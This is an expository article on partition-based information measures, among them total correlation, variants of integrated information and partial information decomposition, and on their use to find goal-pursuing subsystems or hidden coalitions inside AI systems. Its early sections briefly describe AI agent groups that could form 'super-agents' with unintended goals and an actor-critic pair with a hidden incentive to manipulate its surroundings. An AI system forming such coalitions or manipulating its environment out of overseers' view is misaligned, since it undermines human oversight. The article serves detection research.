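# Partition-based information measures for finding agentic subsystems in AI systems

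## The search for unlabelled agents and the quantities it uses

Partition-based information measures compare a system with a copy that lacks the links between its parts, and express in bits how much those links contribute. The simplest was known by 1960. Neuroscientists built on it in the 1990s to describe brains, and researchers have since applied such measures to biological individuals, simulated organisms and, most recently, language models and groups of AI agents. One use in AI is to look for parts that pursue a goal together but that nobody has labelled as an agent.

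Suppose someone has recorded many variables over time, such as the activations of ten thousand units inside a neural network or the outputs of a hundred language models that send one another messages. Some of these variables may together form a subsystem that pursues a goal. The task is to find which ones, and it is hard because the search can't start from a decision about where the subsystems are. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, point out that researchers who study a subsystem through its informational properties typically take its boundary as given. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, imagine visitors to an exoplanet who can take measurements but hardly know what its life looks like, and ask for a procedure that would still pick out the individuals. Someone searching an AI system is better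 placed than the visitors because she can often record the internal variables and rerun the system. But labels such as "layer 12" or "agent 7" reflect how engineers built the system, and a goal-pursuing part may not follow those divisions.

### Two cases

The clearest example inside a single network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board. Manual inspection of every channel showed that 59 of them hold the plan. For example, a high activation on a square in a "right" channel means that the network will push a box to the right once the box reaches that square. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards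 from the targets, and prunes those that run into a wall. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the planning channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

This is a goal-pursuing part that nobody designed, though even here its boundary is debatable. The channels that pass the next move to the output fall outside the 59, yet the researchers could redirect the move about 99% of the time by altering them. Finding the part also required a person to inspect each of 96 channels, in a game with known rules, which is not practical for a large language model. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

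The other case is a group that acts as one agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use a very small group, the actor and critic in an actor-critic program. The critic's objective is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. Neither has the true reward as its objective, yet the pair behaves like a single agent that maximises it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this single-agent description stays faithful to the two-part one under intervention. This matters for safety because the pair has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings that would be missed by a standard incentive analysis of either half. They also worry that larger groups of simple AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that no member has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives fully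 automated corporations as an example, and adds that such groups could emerge from a market in AI services without anyone setting them up.

Grouping candidates by similar behaviour can find coalitions that do not exist and miss ones that do, as Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) explain in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*. A coalition is a group of agents more strongly coupled to one another than to the rest. Two models with the same training data and the same prompt may give the same answers, and so look like a coalition, even though neither carries any information from the other. Conversely, agents may reorganise internally before their behaviour visibly changes, so an observer misses a real coalition. Division of labour can also hide a coalition, since an actor and a critic behave differently. The search therefore needs a measure of dependence between variables, whether or not they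 resemble each other.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The basic quantity is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for communication channels. It is the average uncertainty about a variable $X$ before anyone looks at it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with heads on both sides has 0 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With $H(X,Y)$ for the entropy of the pair taken as one variable,

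$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

If two people record the same toss of a fair coin, their notes share $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit of information. If each tosses a separate coin, the notes share 0 bits.

The two note-takers share a full bit although neither influences the other. This is the trouble with the two identically prompted models over again, and recording internal states instead of outputs does not by itself remove it. Berg and colleagues, who favour internal states, warn that a high value between two agents' hidden states can come from direct interaction, from a common input, or from a mixture of both. Where the common cause is known and on record, one can hold it fixed. Conditional mutual information does this:

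$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(X\mid Z) - H(X\mid Y,Z)$$

Here $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once $Z$ is known. Given the toss, the two notes share 0 bits. Conditioning can also increase the shared information. If two coins are tossed separately and a third variable records whether they match, the coins share 0 bits on their own but 1 bit given the third variable, because either coin then determines the other. This is the simplest case of synergy, which is information that several sources give only together.

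The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes that follow $p$ as though they followed $q$. Describing a two-headed coin as a fair one takes 1 extra bit per toss. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Describing a fair coin as two-headed gives an infinite divergence, because tails occur but have probability zero under that description.

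Total correlation, which Satosi Watanabe described in 1960, extends mutual information from two variables to any number:

$$TC(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_{i=1}^n H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

The results three people write down have a total correlation of $3 - 1 = 2$ bits if they all record the same fair coin toss, and 0 if each person tosses a separate coin.

Total correlation is also a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and this is what connects it to partitions. Cut a system into its single variables and build a partitioned copy, in which each variable keeps its own distribution (its marginal) and varies independently of all the others. The copy's joint distribution is then the product of the marginals. The divergence of the real system from the copy is

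$$D\Big(p(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\Big\|\,\prod_i p(x_i)\Big) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x) - \sum_i\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x_i)$$

where $x$ stands for the whole list of values. The first term on the right is $-H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$. In the second, summing $p(x)$ over every variable except $X_i$ leaves $p(x_i)$, so each $i$ contributes $-\sum p(x_i)\log_2 p(x_i)$, which is $H(X_i)$. The total is the formula for $TC$. The three notes confirm it. In the real system "all heads" and "all tails" each have probability 1/2, in the copy each has 1/8, and $\log_2(\tfrac12 \div \tfrac18) = 2$ bits.

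The same comparison works for coarser cuts, where a part may hold several variables and keeps its internal links. For a bipartition into $A$ and $B$ the divergence is simply $I(A;B)$. Suppose Ann and Ben note down one coin while Cem and Dora note down another. The total correlation of the four notes is $4 - 2 = 2$ bits, a figure that gives no hint of who belongs with whom. The cuts do:

| Cut | Information destroyed |
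|---|---|
| Ann, Ben / Cem, Dora | 0 bits |
| Any one person / the other three | 1 bit |
| Ann, Cem / Ben, Dora | 2 bits |

The partition that loses the least information separates the two groups. Much of the later methodology extends this idea. For example, *The global dynamical complexity of the human brain network* (Arsiwalla and Verschure, 2016) bases its version of integrated information on the divergence between a network's joint distribution and the distribution factorised over its parts.

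### From brain complexity to agency

The line of work that leads from total correlation to the search for agents begins with Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994), in *A measure for brain complexity*. They wanted to capture how the brains of higher vertebrates combine specialised local areas with global integration. Their measure, neural complexity, averages the deviation from independence over subsets of increasing size. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* writes it in terms of total correlation:

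$$C_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\tfrac{i}{N}\,TC(X) - \langle TC(X_i)\rangle\Big]$$

The angle brackets denote the average over all subsets of $i$ variables. Each term compares the average dependence within subsets of a given size with the dependence they would have if it grew in proportion to size. The score is high when components are nearly independent within small subsets but strongly dependent across the whole system. It is low when all the components are independent or when they all vary together exactly.

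Neural complexity scores a system that someone has already marked out. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, the founding paper of integrated information theory, proposed searching for the system instead. Tononi gives the example of a camera chip with a million photodiodes. The chip can enter $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states, so its entropy is enormous, but the camera would work exactly as before if the chip were cut into single photodiodes. Tononi therefore defined integrated information, written Φ, as the information that crosses a system's weakest cut, and proposed finding the system's boundaries by computing Φ for every subset of the elements. A complex is a subset with positive Φ that does not lie inside a larger subset with a higher Φ. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out a much later version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT)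 4.0*.

Tononi wanted to explain consciousness, and in his theory complexes are the subjects of experience. Many researchers dispute this. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) objects to bringing it into the study of agency at all, and argues for defining agency independently of any account of consciousness. The measures can be used independently too, because the number of bits a cut destroys depends on the system's probabilities and the formula, not on any view about experience. The discussion below therefore uses them to look for agents without taking a position on consciousness.

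Krakauer and colleagues had a different motive, which came from biology. They wanted to detect individuals, such as organisms or ant colonies, without presupposing them, and defined an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. One of their quantities is the conditional mutual information $I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n)$, which measures how much the environment's present state $E_n$ adds to what the system's present state $S_n$ already tells us about its next state $S_{n+1}$. A large value suggests that the boundary between system and environment is in the wrong place.

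The thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) looks for entities and agents in a dynamical system by applying total correlation to individual patterns, whereas the usual formula averages over all patterns. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) examines whether the integrated unit is an agent alone or the agent together with its environment. When the two influence each other symmetrically, the answer depends on the strength of the couplings. In some cases the integrated unit is the combined system, so the most integrated set is not always the agent. A 2020 paper by Albantakis and colleagues applied integrated information theory to a simulated agent with a small neural network.

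Work on current AI systems is newer and less settled. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers describe attention heads, groups of agents and human-AI teams as "more than the sum of their parts" without a shared formal criterion, so nobody can compare the claims or properly dispute them.

### A working definition

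There is no agreed definition of an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes minimum requirements: a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour, and an awareness of state that persists between interactions. It also calls for goals that adapt to the environment rather than fixed targets, which would arguably exclude the Sokoban planner. A search should probably use a broader definition. Here, an agentic subsystem is a part of a larger system whose actions on the rest of that system are well described as pursuing a goal. "Well described" follows the behavioural view of Jørgensen and colleagues, who ascribe agency to a group when its joint actions can be successfully predicted by treating them as rational and goal-directed.

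The definition makes three demands, and partition measures bear on them unequally.

*A boundary* separates the variables that belong to the part from those that do not. Some information has to cross it, because a system that neither senses nor affects its surroundings is not an agent, so a method has to find a boundary that little enough information crosses. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) observes that the contents of two exact copies of an object have identical information-theoretic properties. This is not a problem for measures that assess one candidate at a time, but it could matter when a method has to separate many agents that run on the same weights.

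The variables inside the boundary must depend on one another enough to form what *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) calls an integrated, cohesive unit, rather than a loose aggregation. The camera chip fails this requirement even though it has a clear physical edge. Partition measures address the requirement most directly, because they measure how much information would be lost if the variables inside were divided into separate parts.

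None of the formulas above refers to a goal, and behaviour alone is not enough to identify one. As Jørgensen and colleagues note, many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and any variable counts as an agent if it is allowed to "pursue" a quantity that never changes. They therefore call a candidate a non-trivial agent only if its policy changes when the mechanisms around it change. A pair of meshed gears does not meet this condition, even though it is tightly coordinated and easy to separate from the rest of a machine.

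## Comparing a system with its partitioned copy

Total correlation describes a system at one moment. An agent acts over time, so measures of integrated information look at how well a system's past predicts its present, and at how much of that prediction fails once the parts can no longer exchange information. Most of them follow the same procedure:

1. Choose the variables and a time lag. Below, $X$ is the system's state at some moment and $X'$ is its state one lag later.
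2. Choose a partition, which divides the variables into parts $M_1,\dots,M_r$.
3. Build the partitioned copy, which keeps what happens inside each part and removes the links between parts.
4. Measure how far the real system departs from the copy.
5. Repeat this for the other partitions.
6. Keep the partition with the smallest loss, after a correction for the sizes of the parts. This is the minimum information partition, and the loss across it is the integrated information Φ.

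The choice of variables alone can decide the result. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) describes two components that can each take $2^n$ values, where the lower one copies the upper one. Treated as two variables, they integrate $n$ bits, so a large $n$ gives a large Φ. But if each component consists of $n$ binary elements, and each lower element copies the one directly above it, the system is $n$ unconnected pairs. Each pair integrates 1 bit, and the whole system integrates 0. Treating a whole layer of a neural network as one variable could likewise make unconnected parts appear integrated.

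The choice of lag also affects Φ. In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, Barrett and Seth (2011) simulated a network whose connections acted at delays of one, two and three steps, and found the highest Φ at a lag of two.

### The weakest cut

The procedure keeps the smallest loss for the reason that the four people's coin notes illustrated: if any cut is free, the set isn't one thing, however much the other cuts destroy. Taking the plain minimum has a drawback, though. A single binary unit can send at most 1 bit per step and receive at most 1 bit, while the two halves of an eight-unit network can exchange up to 4 bits in each direction. Cutting off one unit will therefore usually look cheapest, and Φ will be trivially small for almost any system. Balduzzi and Tononi correct for this by dividing the loss by

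$$K = (r-1)\,\min_k H(M_k)$$

where $r$ is the number of parts and the minimum picks out the part with the least entropy. The partition with the smallest *normalised* loss is the minimum information partition. Φ itself is the loss across that partition *before* normalisation, so that it remains an amount of information.

This two-stage rule makes Φ unstable, as Barrett and Seth found in a simulated network of eight units. The true minimum partition had a normalised loss of 0.0213 and an uneven partition had 0.0218, but their losses before normalisation were 0.1266 and 0.0966. A tiny estimation error can therefore lead the rule to select the wrong partition and change the reported Φ by about a quarter. Increasing the data from 3,000 to 10,000 points did not help, as the number of runs out of ten that gave a value near the true one fell from six to four. In another network, Φ jumped as they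 gradually weakened a single connection. They conclude that it is hard to give any particular value of Φ a physical meaning, because it always depends partly on an arbitrary normalisation.

Another way to handle uneven cuts is to consider only cuts into equal halves, which need no normalisation. Toker and Sommer (2016), in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, object that the brain's functional subnetworks are unlikely to divide it exactly in half. They cut instead along the network's modules, which are groups of nodes with denser connections inside than outside. The objection also applies to AI systems such as the Sokoban network, where 59 of 96 channels hold the plan, so any cut into halves of 48 would split the planner. IIT 4.0, the 2023 version of integrated information theory, instead divides the loss by the largest number of connections that the cut could affect. Albantakis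 and colleagues report that this correctly finds the boundary between two large groups joined by a narrow bridge, where other rules might split off single units.

### Three formulas for recorded data

Balduzzi and Tononi imagine starting the system in each possible state with equal probability. They compare how much information its present state gives about its past with how much the parts give separately. Averaged over states, the loss from partitioning has two equivalent forms: the information the parts fail to supply, and the extra uncertainty they leave. Barrett and Seth wanted a measure for recordings, so they replaced the equal probabilities with the observed ones. The two forms are then no longer equivalent and give two different measures.

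*Whole-minus-sum Φ* subtracts the information that each part carries about itself over time from the information that the whole carries:

$$\varphi = I(X;X') - \sum_k I(M_k;M_k')$$

*Stochastic interaction*, which the mathematician Nihat Ay had introduced earlier as a measure of complexity, is the added uncertainty about the present when each part has only its own past to go on:

$$SI = \sum_k H(M_k'\mid M_k) - H(X'\mid X)$$

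The connection between them is simple. Since $H(M_k'\mid M_k) = H(M_k') - I(M_k;M_k')$, and the same holds for the whole,

$$SI = \varphi + \sum_k H(M_k') - H(X') = \varphi + TC(M_1',\dots,M_r')$$

Stochastic interaction equals whole-minus-sum Φ plus the total correlation between the parts' present states. The total correlation includes any dependence between the parts at the same moment, whatever its cause.

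Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, argue that a measure of integration should never be negative and should never exceed $I(X;X')$, the total information that passes from past to present. Whole-minus-sum Φ can break the lower limit and stochastic interaction can break the upper one. Their alternative, *geometric Φ*, is the divergence between the real system and the closest copy in which each part's present depends only on its own past:

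$$\Phi_G = \min_q D\big(p(X,X')\,\big\|\,q(X,X')\big)\quad\text{where } q(M_k'\mid X) = q(M_k'\mid M_k)\ \text{for every } k$$

$\Phi_G$ cannot exceed $I(X;X')$ because one permitted copy makes the present independent of the past. When $q$ is chosen well, the divergence from that copy is at most $I(X;X')$, and the divergence from the closest copy is no larger. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, $\Phi_G$ is half the logarithm of the factor by which the prediction error (measured by the determinant of the error covariance) grows when each part is predicted only from its own past. In general there is no closed formula, and the closest copy has to be found numerically.

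The measures differ in which links the copy lacks. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, describe three copies. The copy for geometric Φ lacks only influences from one part's past to another part's present. The copy for stochastic interaction also lacks dependence between the parts' present states. In the third copy, the parts are fully independent, past and present, and the copy's divergence from the real system is the mutual information between the parts. Each copy lacks more links than the one before, including all of the links that one lacks, so for any given partition geometric Φ is the smallest of the three values and mutual information the largest. Whole-minus-sum Φ does not fit this order because, on recorded data, it is a difference between two amounts of information rather than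 a divergence from a copy, so it can be negative.

### Two binary units over one step

A two-unit system has only one possible cut, so the formulas can be compared without search or normalisation. Three of the systems below are deterministic, so their randomness has to come from the starting state, which is assumed to vary across many runs. In the systems whose units keep or swap their values, a separate fair coin toss sets each unit's starting value. In the clone system, a single toss sets both. In the last system, a new toss sets both units at every step. All information values are in bits.

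| System | $I(X;X')$ | Sum over parts | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Stochastic interaction | Geometric Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units keep their own values | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Units swap values | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Locked clones keep their shared value | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both units copy a fresh shared coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The independent units score zero on every measure, as they should. When the units swap states, a unit's own past gives no information about its present, but the two pasts together determine both present states.

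The clones show how whole-minus-sum Φ becomes negative. The pair carries one bit from past to present. Each clone carries that same bit, so the formula subtracts it twice: $1 - (1+1) = -1$. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) traces such negative values to redundancy, which enters the formula with a minus sign. A positive value means that the whole predicts its future better than the separate parts do. A zero or negative value is inconclusive, because redundancy may have cancelled real interaction. This is a problem in AI systems, where many units or many copies of one model may hold the same information.

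Stochastic interaction instead gives a false signal for the shared coin. Neither unit affects the other and no information passes from past to present, yet the score is 1 bit, all of it from the total correlation between the present states. Two language models that read the same new message could produce the same false signal. The clones do not cause this error because each clone's own past already predicts their shared value.

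Geometric Φ is zero for both the clones and the shared coin, since in neither system does a unit's present depend on the other unit's past once its own past is known. For the swap it is 1 bit rather than 2, because the copy can still correlate the two units' present values, even though it can't make either one depend on the other unit's past. The closest copy gives each unit a random new value and makes the two new values match exactly when the old ones matched. The swap also preserves matches, so this copy reproduces 1 of the swap's 2 bits.

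All three formulas fail after a small change to the shared coin example. Suppose one unit copies each toss at once and the other copies it one step later. The late unit's present value then always equals the early unit's past value, as if it had read it. Whole-minus-sum Φ, stochastic interaction and geometric Φ all equal 1 bit, although neither unit affects the other. Oizumi and colleagues acknowledge that their causal interactions are statistical inferences from observation and need not reflect physical causes. Telling the late copier from a unit that really reads its neighbour requires either recording the coin or intervening.

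### Cutting by intervention

The causal versions of Φ start from interventions. The investigator sets the system to each of its possible states in turn and finds the probability of each possible next state. The cuts operate on the resulting transition table. How often the system enters a given state on its own does not affect the calculation.

Setting the two clones to different values shows that they are independent, since each keeps its own value. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) lists cause-side scores for small systems under successive versions of the theory. Units that keep their values score 0 in every version listed, while units that swap values score 2 in the 2008, 2014 and 2023 versions. The late copier is also easy to detect, because it ignores any value the investigator forces on its neighbour.

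The 2014 version, IIT 3.0, examines a system mechanism by mechanism, where a mechanism is any subset of the system's elements in their current state. Each mechanism makes some past and future states more likely than others. *What Does ‘Information’ Mean in Integrated Information Theory?* explains that the effect of cutting a mechanism into parts is measured as the distance between two probability distributions over past or future states. The whole mechanism specifies the first, and the second is the product of the distributions specified by the separated parts.

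IIT 4.0 cuts the system's connections and puts noise in their place. Suppose that unit $j$ receives input from units $x$, whose connections the partition cuts, and from units $y$, whose connections it leaves intact. In the copy, the probability of $j$'s next state $s_j'$ is its average over all the states of $x$:

$$p^{\text{cut}}(s_j'\mid s) = \frac{1}{|\Omega_x|}\sum_{x} p(s_j'\mid x,y)$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the system and $|\Omega_x|$ is the number of states that the cut inputs can take. Multiplying these probabilities over all units gives the copy's transition table. The theory then takes the future state $s'$ that the current state most strongly specifies, and scores the cut by

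$$\varphi_e = p(s'\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s)}{p^{\text{cut}}(s'\mid s)}$$

with negative values set to zero. A matching formula covers the past, and the smaller of the two results counts. In the swap, the current state fixes the next state with probability 1. If noise replaces both connections, each unit has an even chance of landing on the right value, so the copy reaches the right state with probability 1/4 and the score is $\log_2 4 = 2$.

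The cuts in IIT 4.0 also have a direction, so a partition can remove a part's inputs, its outputs or both. *System Integrated Information* justifies this by arguing that every part of a genuine whole must both affect the rest and be affected by it. This changes the results for one-way systems. If one unit copies another that always returns to zero, the pair scores 1 bit in the 2008 version of IIT and 0 in the 2014 and 2023 versions. A system scores zero in IIT 4.0 unless every unit can reach every other by following the connections in their direction, so a purely feedforward network scores zero no matter how well it pursues a goal.

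The causal versions also disagree about which systems are more integrated. In Griffith's list, two units that each compute the AND of both values score 0.189 under the 2008 version, 1.484 under the 2014 version and 0.500 under the 2023 version. Two units that each compute the exclusive-or of both values score 1 under all three. The versions use different scales, so their scores are hard to compare directly, but the AND pair ranks above the exclusive-or pair in the 2014 version and below it in the other two. A 2025 revision, *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, gives zero to every deterministic system by design. It keeps the directed cuts of IIT 4.0 and adds a term for how far the system itself supplies the range of states from which it selects one. Griffith also disputes that the swap is integrated. He argues that two brain hemispheres that merely copied their states back and forth would not amount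 to one mind, because the information never comes together anywhere.

### What each version requires

Whole-minus-sum Φ, stochastic interaction and geometric Φ can be computed from recordings alone, but the recordings must be long and the system's statistics must stay constant throughout. The statistics may drift during a long recording, and a short one may miss states that the system normally visits. A conversation among AI agents may well be too short and also have statistics that drift. If the variables are Gaussian, whole-minus-sum Φ and stochastic interaction can be computed directly from covariances. Otherwise one has to estimate full probability distributions, and the data needed grow quickly with the number of variables.

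The causal versions require much more. They need the probability of every next state given every possible current state. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* calls these probabilities nearly impossible to obtain for a real neural system, because some states may never occur during the experiment. The causal versions also need discrete states, because a variable that can take any real value has no unique "equally likely" distribution to start from. IIT 4.0 also assumes that the units' next states are independent of one another given the present state of the whole. A hidden coin flip that sets two units at once violates this assumption, so the model must include the coin as a separate unit.

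Engineers can set an artificial network's activations at will, which removes one of these obstacles, but the size of the table is still a problem. Ten binary units have 1,024 states, a hundred have about $10^{30}$, and real activations are continuous rather than binary. Most of those states would also never occur in use.

Observational measures and measures based on all possible states differ in what they measure as well as in the effort they take. Barrett and Seth describe the observational measures as measures of a process, whereas a measure based on all possible states is closer to a measure of capacity. An observational measure may miss a group of units that could plan together but stays idle during the recording, while an intervention could still reveal it. But someone who wants to know which agents are coordinating *now* has little use for couplings that appear only in states the system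 never enters.

### How far the measures disagree

There are many more candidate measures than the ones above. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classified them by how they factorise the system (5 options), which distributions they compare (12 options) and how they quantify the difference (7 options). Only a handful of the 420 combinations met a minimum of desirable properties, and some of those were identical.

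Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, tested whether the choice matters in practice. They compared the three observational measures above with three others:

- *Integrated synergy* counts only the predictive information that the parts supply jointly.
- *Decoder-based Φ* is the information about the past that a decoder loses if it ignores the links between the parts.
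- *Causal density* is the average flow of information from one part to another.

The test systems were linear networks with Gaussian noise, some with two nodes and some with eight. The comparison used only cuts into equal halves and left out normalisation. This separates the effect of the formula well from that of the partition search, but the results give little evidence about discrete systems or the strongly nonlinear dynamics of a trained neural network.

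Mediano and colleagues fed noise into both nodes of the two-node network and made the noise increasingly similar across them. As the noise becomes identical, the nodes become copies of each other, so a good measure should fall towards zero. Integrated synergy, decoder-based Φ and causal density did. Whole-minus-sum Φ fell below zero, stochastic interaction rose without limit, and geometric Φ did not change. These last three results are the same errors as in the table of two binary units, but here the nodes influence each other.

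Some of these contrasts were weaker in the larger networks. In an eight-node network that an earlier search had optimised for high Φ, whole-minus-sum Φ stayed positive. Shared noise reduced the better-behaved measures much less sharply, and integrated synergy even rose slightly.

Mediano and colleagues then ranked six eight-node networks with different wiring, this time without shared noise. The measures agreed more than before. All six measures ranked the fully connected network last, and four ranked a one-way ring first. The other two, stochastic interaction and causal density, ranked a network with optimised connection strengths first and the ring second. Geometric Φ and integrated synergy gave the same ranking as plain $I(X;X')$, which involves no cut, so the cut added nothing to their ranking of these six networks. The rankings also did not follow the usual idea of a complex network.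 The small-world index is high for networks that combine tight local clusters with short paths between distant nodes, and its correlation with the rankings was about −0.4 for geometric Φ, decoder-based Φ and integrated synergy.

A measure of the balance between independence and unity should peak when a network's nodes are moderately correlated. In random networks, decoder-based Φ, integrated synergy, geometric Φ and causal density all peaked this way, while stochastic interaction mostly rose with correlation and whole-minus-sum Φ mostly fell. No two measures agreed consistently across the whole study. Mediano and colleagues recommend further work on integrated synergy, decoder-based Φ and causal density, but consider whole-minus-sum Φ too erratic to be promising for real data.

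## Separating synergy from redundancy and transfer

Whole-minus-sum Φ gives two locked clones −1 bit because the formula subtracts their shared bit twice. Redundancy, synergy and plain transfer between units all enter the same total, so we cannot separate them using Φ alone. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, splits the total into separate amounts. However, its equations do not determine one of these amounts, and researchers have proposed at least 19 ways to define it.

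### Four amounts and three equations

PID in its simplest form has two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a target $Y$. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate the idea with letters. If one letter holds an encrypted message and a second explains how to decrypt it, neither is any use alone, and the information is synergistic. If both letters hold the same plain text, the information is redundant. Whatever only one source provides is unique to that source. With $R$ for redundancy, $S$ for synergy and $U_1$, $U_2$ for the unique amounts,

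$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

There are three equations for four unknowns. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives

$$R - S = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

so ordinary mutual information fixes the difference between redundancy and synergy but neither amount by itself.

In extreme cases, the difference $R - S$ is enough to determine both redundancy and synergy, as long as no amount can be negative. Suppose the sources are two independent fair coin tosses and the target is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. Each coin alone gives 0 bits about the target, so $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are all zero. Together the coins give 1 bit, which must be synergy. If both sources and the target instead record the same toss, each source gives 1 bit and the pair also gives 1 bit, so $R - S = 1$.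 Since $R$ cannot exceed the 1 bit that each source gives, there is 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy.

Most cases are less clear-cut. If the target is 1 only when both coins land heads, each coin gives 0.311 bits and the two together give 0.811, so $R - S$ is −0.189. Redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, and synergy anything from 0.189 to 0.5. Getting a single answer requires a definition of redundancy, called a redundancy function, which then determines the other three amounts.

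The simplest redundancy function in common use is the *minimum mutual information*, or MMI:

$$R_{\text{MMI}} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\ I(X_2;Y)\}$$

For the two-heads target, MMI gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, both at the top of their ranges. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that if all amounts are non-negative, redundancy cannot exceed the smaller of the two mutual informations. MMI always sets redundancy to that maximum. Because $R - S$ is fixed, any synergy value reported from MMI is also the highest that the data allow.

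### Sixteen amounts for two units

PID can be applied to a system over time by treating the units' past states $X_1$ and $X_2$ as sources and their joint future $X' = (X_1',X_2')$ as the target. This shows where information came from but not where it went, because the two futures are lumped together. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, remove this limitation with integrated information decomposition (ΦID). Information can be redundant, unique to unit 1, unique to unit 2 or synergistic in the past, and it can take any of the same four forms in the future. This gives sixteen amounts. For example, $U_1\to U_2$ is information that only unit 1 held and that only unit 2 holds afterwards. Mediano and colleagues sort them into six modes:

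| Mode | Amounts | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | $R\to R$, $U_1\to U_1$, $U_2\to U_2$, $S\to S$ | It stays where it was |
| Transfer | $U_1\to U_2$, $U_2\to U_1$ | It moves to the other unit |
| Copy | $U_1\to R$, $U_2\to R$ | One unit held it, now both do |
| Erasure | $R\to U_1$, $R\to U_2$ | Both units held it, now one does |
| Downward causation | $S\to U_1$, $S\to U_2$, $S\to R$ | It was only in the pair, now single units hold it |
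| Upward causation | $U_1\to S$, $U_2\to S$, $R\to S$ | Single units held it, now it is only in the pair |

As with PID, there is one fewer equation than unknowns. In ΦID this is true even after a redundancy function is chosen, so ΦID also needs a value for $R\to R$, the information that either unit's past gives about either unit's future. The MMI version sets this value to the smallest of the four mutual informations $I(X_i;X_j')$.

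The decomposition explains exactly what whole-minus-sum Φ adds up. The information that unit 1 carries about its own future consists of $R\to R$, $R\to U_1$, $U_1\to R$ and $U_1\to U_1$, and likewise for unit 2. The whole contains each of the sixteen amounts once. Subtracting both units' own information leaves the two transfer amounts and the seven that involve synergy, minus one $R\to R$, because that amount was in both units' totals. The correction is to add it back. With MMI, Mediano and colleagues obtain

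$$\Phi_R = I(X;X') - \sum_i I(X_i;X_i') + \min_{i,j} I(X_i;X_j')$$

The next table applies this to three systems from the earlier comparison of formulas and three that Mediano and colleagues constructed. Each unit's starting value is a fair coin toss, independent of the others except in the clones.

| System | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Corrected Φ | Non-zero amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units keep their own values | 0 | 0 | $U_1\to U_1 = 1$, $U_2\to U_2 = 1$ |
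| Units swap values | 2 | 2 | $U_1\to U_2 = 1$, $U_2\to U_1 = 1$ |
| Locked clones keep their shared value | −1 | 0 | $R\to R = 1$ |
| Unit 2 copies unit 1, unit 1 gets a new toss | 1 | 1 | $U_1\to U_2 = 1$ |
| Unit 1 becomes the XOR of both, unit 2 gets a new toss | 1 | 1 | $S\to U_1 = 1$ |
| Both get new random values, but a matching pair stays matching and a differing pair stays differing | 1 | 1 | $S\to S = 1$ |

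The last-column entries for the first two systems assume a redundancy function that is zero for independent sources. MMI does not meet this condition, as explained below.

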